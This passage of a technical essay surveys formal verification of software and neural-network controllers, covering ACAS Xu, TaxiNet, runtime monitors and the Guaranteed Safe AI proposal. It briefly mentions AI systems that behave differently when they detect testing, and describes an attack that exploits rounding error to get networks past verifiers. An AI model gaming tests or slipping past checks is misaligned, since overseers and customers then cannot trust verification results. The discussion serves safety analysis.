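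The 12 protocol bugs in the unverified systems were only about 2% of the 555 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues sampled. Far more were in storage (230) and management tools (160), which the three verified systems mostly lacked. Jones (2017), in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods, given equal resources. Fonseca and colleagues didn't attempt this, and they warn against comparing bug counts between research prototypes and mature products. Protocol errors are hard to find by testing, though, so removing them may matter more than their number suggests.

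None of these studies shows that proving one part of a program makes the code around it worse, though some critics suspect that proofs merely push errors into the assumptions. The shim layers would probably have contained the same bugs without any proofs. The danger is that a team may test less because its software is called "verified", when testing is the only check on the assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues found that the code at the boundary was usually a few hundred lines long, and they built a tool to test only that boundary, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient, because testers know where to look.

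This record partly supports the claim that formal verification would have prevented the Ariane accident. Proofs can exclude run-time errors like the overflow of BH, as Astrée did for Airbus. But the proofs in these studies did not eliminate false assumptions like the one behind that overflow, interface faults, or missing requirements of the kind Lutz counted. These faults also caused most of the crashes.

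## What this implies for systems with neural networks

The false assumptions that remained in verified software were about things somebody could write down, such as whether a server receives the same message twice. The assumptions behind a neural network are harder to identify. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers now use such networks to help control drones, robots and cars. A reader of the SRI's code could find the unprotected conversion of BH, but nobody can tell from a list of weights what must be true of the world for the network to work.

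### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, and the controller brakes fully once the estimate falls to 45 m.

Let e be the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true distance. Braking begins at a true distance of 45 − e, so the car stops in time if

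45 − e ≥ 40, which means e ≤ 5.

An engineer can therefore prove that the car always stops in time if the network never overestimates the distance by more than 5 m. If fog makes it overestimate by 8 m, braking begins 37 m from the obstacle and the car hits it at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 37), or about 5.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, because it covers only errors of up to 5 m.

The margin of 5 m also holds for only one speed and one road surface. At 21 m/s the car needs 44.1 m to stop, leaving a margin of 0.9 m. At the original speed on a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m and hits the obstacle even with a perfect sensor. An engineer who reused the network and its proof in a faster car would repeat the mistake that Ariane's engineers made with BH.

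A closed-loop proof does this calculation for controllers that are too complicated for one line of algebra. It needs a model of the plant, which is the physical thing under control, as well as the network and a description of the sensor. If x is the state of the plant (here, distance and speed) and δ is a short time step, then

next x = x + δ · f(x, N(h(x))).

The sensor h turns the state into a reading, the network N turns the reading into a command, and f gives the rate at which the state changes under that command.

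The analyser starts with a set of possible states and calculates a superset of the states that can follow. Suppose the distance is between 60 and 61 m, the speed is between 19 and 20 m/s, and δ is 0.05 seconds. Without braking, the distance falls by 0.95 to 1 m, so it now lies between 59 and 60.05 m. The analyser repeats this step until the car must have stopped. If none of the supersets includes a collision, the car is safe for every state in the starting set.

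The supersets tend to grow too large. Near 45 m, some states in the set lead to braking and others don't, so the analyser has to allow for any deceleration between 0 and 5 m/s². If it stores only intervals, it also loses the fact that the cars that haven't braked yet are farther away. It may then report a collision that no real car would have, just as interval analysis raised a false alarm on the rate limiter. Analysts reduce these errors by splitting the starting states into small cells, following several steps at once, or working backwards from the collision.

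### Proofs about the network alone

The best-known test case for such methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the right manoeuvre for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. Researchers later proposed compressing the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. The networks use the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five commands: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

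In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, a solver that proves statements about a network's outputs, for example, that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This was an advance because these networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. But the proof covers one run of the network at a time, so it doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough or that the next command won't undo it.

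*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the whole control loop. Bak and Tran began with every possible near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. They worked back from each one a second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions in which the networks would have given the command that led there. If such a path goes back to where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, the system can steer an aircraft from a safe distance into a near-collision.

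The search rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of the network to keep the number of cases manageable. It also used favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, aircraft that obey each command at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, it usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and such encounters were also unsafe when replayed on the original networks without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In another, the command jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, when the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180° to 180°.

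The unsafe cases are strong evidence against this prototype because the fault exists even in ideal conditions, and real sensors and pilots would have to make up for it. They don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the fault. Bak and Tran also used the same method to prove safety, but only for the networks with rounded inputs and only for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, about the speed of sound. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision with the original networks.

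Proof also did better than testing here. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When they started at different altitudes, a batch contained 0.07 on average, so a tester would need about 21 million encounters to expect one near-collision.

### Rounding

Proofs about a network usually treat its arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked image classifiers that a verifier had proved robust for certain images, meaning that no change to the pixels below a set size could alter the classification. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then made tiny random changes within the permitted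 range until the running network gave a different answer.

They tried this on 64 images, half handwritten digits and half small colour photographs, with five ways of doing the same calculation on a processor or graphics card. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The method with the largest rounding errors, which is also a fast one, accounted for 32 of the successes.

These images were deliberately borderline, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. Errors in the seventh decimal place are unlikely to matter for a car with a margin of several metres. The attack matters more if someone wants the proof to be wrong. Jia and Rinard also built a network that a second verifier wrongly accepted as robust, and a supplier could do the same to get a network past a customer's checks.

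As with the missing limit in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, the proof was about a slightly different machine. This fault is easier to repair than a wrong assumption about fog, because engineers know how computers round. They can include the largest possible rounding error in the proof, or restrict the network to coarse numerical steps so that the errors disappear.

### Images without a specification

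The ACAS Xu networks take a few inputs with clear meanings, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances, angles and speeds. A camera produces thousands of pixel values, and nobody has written a specification of which combinations show a runway, so developers train the network on labelled examples instead. Robustness to small pixel changes is easy to state formally and has become a common substitute for a specification, but fog changes an image by far more than these proofs cover.

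Developers could at least describe the conditions in which they expect the network to work, known as its operational design domain. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data for training and testing runway detectors, finds that earlier studies of vision-based landing rarely described this domain in detail and typically relied on private data or a single simulator. The SRI's specification had a similar omission, as it left out Ariane 5's trajectory data.

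One way to get the missing specification is to derive it from the rest of the system, as the braking example did with e ≤ 5. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automated this for TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line, and a controller steers using the estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35° away from it.

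The researchers left the camera and the network out of the analysis. They first checked that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is right. Then they let the estimates take any value and removed every sequence of estimates that could lead the aircraft off the taxiway. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, so any network that violates it can cause an accident.

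Păsăreanu and colleagues' simplest model divides the taxiway into three strips and the aircraft's heading into three ranges, so the network has nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so any of those three is safe, even though two are wrong about the aircraft's position or heading. Engineers can test this requirement on labelled images without defining what a taxiway looks like. But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network always meet it.

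### Monitors and what happens when they trip

Since the researchers couldn't prove the assumption, they proposed checking it with a monitor, a program that runs while the aircraft moves. The system relies on a camera to estimate the aircraft's position, so the monitor has no true position to compare the estimates with and uses only their sequence. In the simplest model, for example, one right turn from the centre line puts the aircraft in the right-hand strip, pointing right, so the monitor accepts only an estimate that leads to a left turn and flags any other.

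A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the aircraft in this model never leaves the taxiway with the monitor running, whatever the camera shows. The guarantee depends on the aircraft's starting position and on a model of its movement that omits gusts and slippery patches.

The drawback is that the monitor sometimes stops a system that was in no danger. The researchers estimated how often this happens from the error rates they measured for TaxiNet on 11,108 images. Over a long enough run, the monitor is almost certain to trip, although the probability rises much more slowly with a more accurate network.

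How a system responds to a detected error matters as much as the detection. The SRI also detected its own error, and its specified response destroyed the rocket. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually brake and wait for a pilot, but one about to land has fewer options. A monitor therefore prevents an accident only if the designers have given the system a safe way to continue or stop, and have checked that fallback as carefully as normal operation.

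For the braking car, the monitor could use radar as a second sensor. If the radar is accurate to within 1 m, the car can brake when the camera's estimate exceeds the radar's by more than 4 m. Any overestimate that the monitor misses is then at most 4 + 1 = 5 m, which the proof allows, while an overestimate of 8 m in fog always makes the car brake. The proof now depends on the radar's accuracy instead of the camera's, which helps if engineers can establish the radar's accuracy in fog more easily.

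### Bright images and dark images

Analysts can estimate how likely errors are instead of ruling them out. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier TaxiNet study by largely the same group, replaced the camera and network with a table that lists, for each true position, how often the network gave each estimate on test images. A model checker can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves its permitted area. The method works for networks of any size, but it assumes the test images are representative of what the camera will record.

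Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found how much this assumption matters when they split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that was very likely to start centred and straight, they calculated the worst-case probability of an error over two stretches of 20 time steps:

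| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. The result depends on the images, much as the analyser's result for BH depended on the trajectory it was given.

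Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If the probability of error in each stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each stretch in a condition at least as good as the one the rule requires at the start, the probability over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε at 1%, the upper bound for ten stretches is 9.6%. The rule covers the listed conditions in any order, but someone who knows the application has to write the list. If it contains only "bright" and "dark", the result doesn't cover fog.

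### Proofs with a simulated camera

The newest approach includes the camera in the proof by replacing it with another neural network, which generates the images the camera might take in each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies it to a car that has to brake for an obstacle. The car may start up to 60 m away and travel at up to 30 m/s, and its network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car would avoid the obstacle from each cell, for every image the generator could produce.

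For a version with grey images, the best earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided. The new procedure used the same image generator and decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. Most of these failures probably reveal little about the network, because full braking in the model is 7.93 m/s², and by the stopping-distance formula about 32% of the starting states leave too little room for any controller to stop. For colour images, with a new generator, the procedure has decided more than 80% of the cells and has not yet been tried on almost all of the rest.

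The new generator also makes the assumption about the camera easier to inspect. Earlier generators varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so nobody could say which weather a proof covered. The new one takes physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer can check whether the ranges include fog, much as a reviewer could have checked a contract on the SRI.

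Their proofs hold for the generated images, but no proof connects those images to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on images from a driving simulator. On a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.71 in grey and 0.82 in colour against simulator images it hadn't trained on. The earlier generators scored less than 0.5.

A team that insists on a proof may also have to accept less accurate estimates. The researchers compared three versions of the distance-estimating network with a budget of about 10 hours on a graphics processor. They proved 120 cells safe with a small network of a simple type, whose average error was 0.38 m, but only 10 cells with a much larger network, whose average error was 0.17 m. Either average would be acceptable for the car with a 5 m margin, where the largest error in bad weather matters much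 more.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from cars and aircraft to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers should equip an AI system with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
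- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

In the braking example, the world model is the car's motion and the limit on the sensor's error, the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the verifier is the algebra. The people behind the proposal include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex and the braking proofs of 2026.

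Advocates of formal verification mainly argue that tests can't provide the confidence that dangerous systems need. Testers may miss a serious failure, an attacker may be better at finding one, and a system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Random simulation rarely found the near-collisions in ACAS Xu, which supports the argument that testers may miss serious failures. The record of CompCert and the verified protocols also counts in favour of proof.

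The world model may be wrong, as the Ariane engineers' assumption about BH was. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to this objection.

They say, first, that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that a proof shows to be safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in 10,000, this is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 10,000 steps in just over eight minutes, so ε has to be extremely small for the guarantee to be useful. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and the Ariane engineers were so confident about BH that they would presumably have estimated it as near zero.

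Another answer is that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, and if that is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but the proposal needs more. A planner needs to predict the results of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every harmful result of everything the system might do. The planner's model may also be a set of weights that nobody can inspect, and it may not exist until the dangerous system does.

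The last answer is the strongest, because every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Tests rest on assumptions too. A car may drive a million miles without an accident and then start having accidents because other drivers have begun to behave differently around it. Jézéquel and Meyer defended contracts for the same reason, that they make assumptions explicit. In both cases, a written assumption helps only if somebody checks it.

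### How much of the world a proof needs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. The scale starts with no model, then a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and rises to models that engineers have proved faithful to the laws of physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. An overflow analyser reaches the top level when its user specifies no input range. The image generator for the braking car is a trained simulator, so it belongs near the bottom, although its inputs have a physical meaning.

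How hard it is to build a good model depends on what the specification mentions. The car's specification mentions distance and speed, and engineers can measure braking on a wet road. For a system that designs drugs, the specification might limit a molecule's toxicity. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that perfect physics wouldn't be enough here, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critical talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, but the talk supports the point by noting that the function of a large share of human RNA is still unknown.

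People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should include a set of possible actions for each person, and that the proof should cover them all. If the set is too small, the proof omits the accident, as it did for the Therac-25 when the modelled nurse never edited the treatment data, but few useful systems will pass if it includes everything a person could do. For a chatbot, the set would also have to include whatever readers might do with its answers.

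Even when a proof is complete and has been checked, the customer has to know that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. A customer can't easily check that the hardware matches the design, or that an online AI service is running the verified program. AWS had a small version of this problem when its code drifted from its design.

Supporters can reply that a world model needs only enough detail for its specification, and that engineers can design systems to make proof easier. Bak and Tran did this by rounding the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks, so that each network behaved like a large table that a computer could check entry by entry. This reply is convincing for machines with a narrow task and few relevant quantities, but much weaker for general-purpose AI, which is meant to act in situations its designers did not list.

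### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work required to write proofs was a good reason to expect little from such plans. In mathematics, that has changed. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

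Dalrymple and colleagues expected in 2024 that progress in automated reasoning would make the verifier's job much easier, and they were right. The mathematical results are less informative about the world model and the specification. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was settled centuries ago, and it makes no claims about the physical world. The work on finite groups exposed errors in published arguments, most of them minor, but those were errors in reasoning. Checking the reasoning would not expose a false premise about a rocket's trajectory, because every step after it can be correct.

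If proofs cost less, a project can analyse every program it uses, including software inside equipment that it regards as already qualified, so the SRI would be less likely to go unanalysed. It can repeat the proof after each change, as AWS began to do with its comparison of model and code. It can also attempt the same proof under many assumptions and report which ones the result depends on. For the braking car, this would show that the proof fails if e exceeds 5 m or if the brakes decelerate the car at less than about 4.4 m/s².

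AI systems might also help examine the assumptions themselves, as language models did by listing operator errors for the Therac-25. An AI agent could search thousands of pages of project documents for a limit such as the one on BH and ask for the trajectory. This would address the cause of the Ariane accident more directly than a proof, but the agent would need access to several companies' documents. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified software written by AI is welcome but no substitute for work on AI safety, partly because an approach restricted to verified tools couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

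The five links of a prevention claim give a rough idea of the gain. If easier proofs made it certain that somebody analysed the right component for the right property, and the other three links each kept their arbitrary 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would rise from 59% to 0.9³, or about 73%. A counterexample that engineers can replay, like the near-collisions of ACAS Xu, could raise it further by making the warning easier to believe. The accuracy of the environment's description would still depend on measurements, such as how far the camera overestimates distances in fog.
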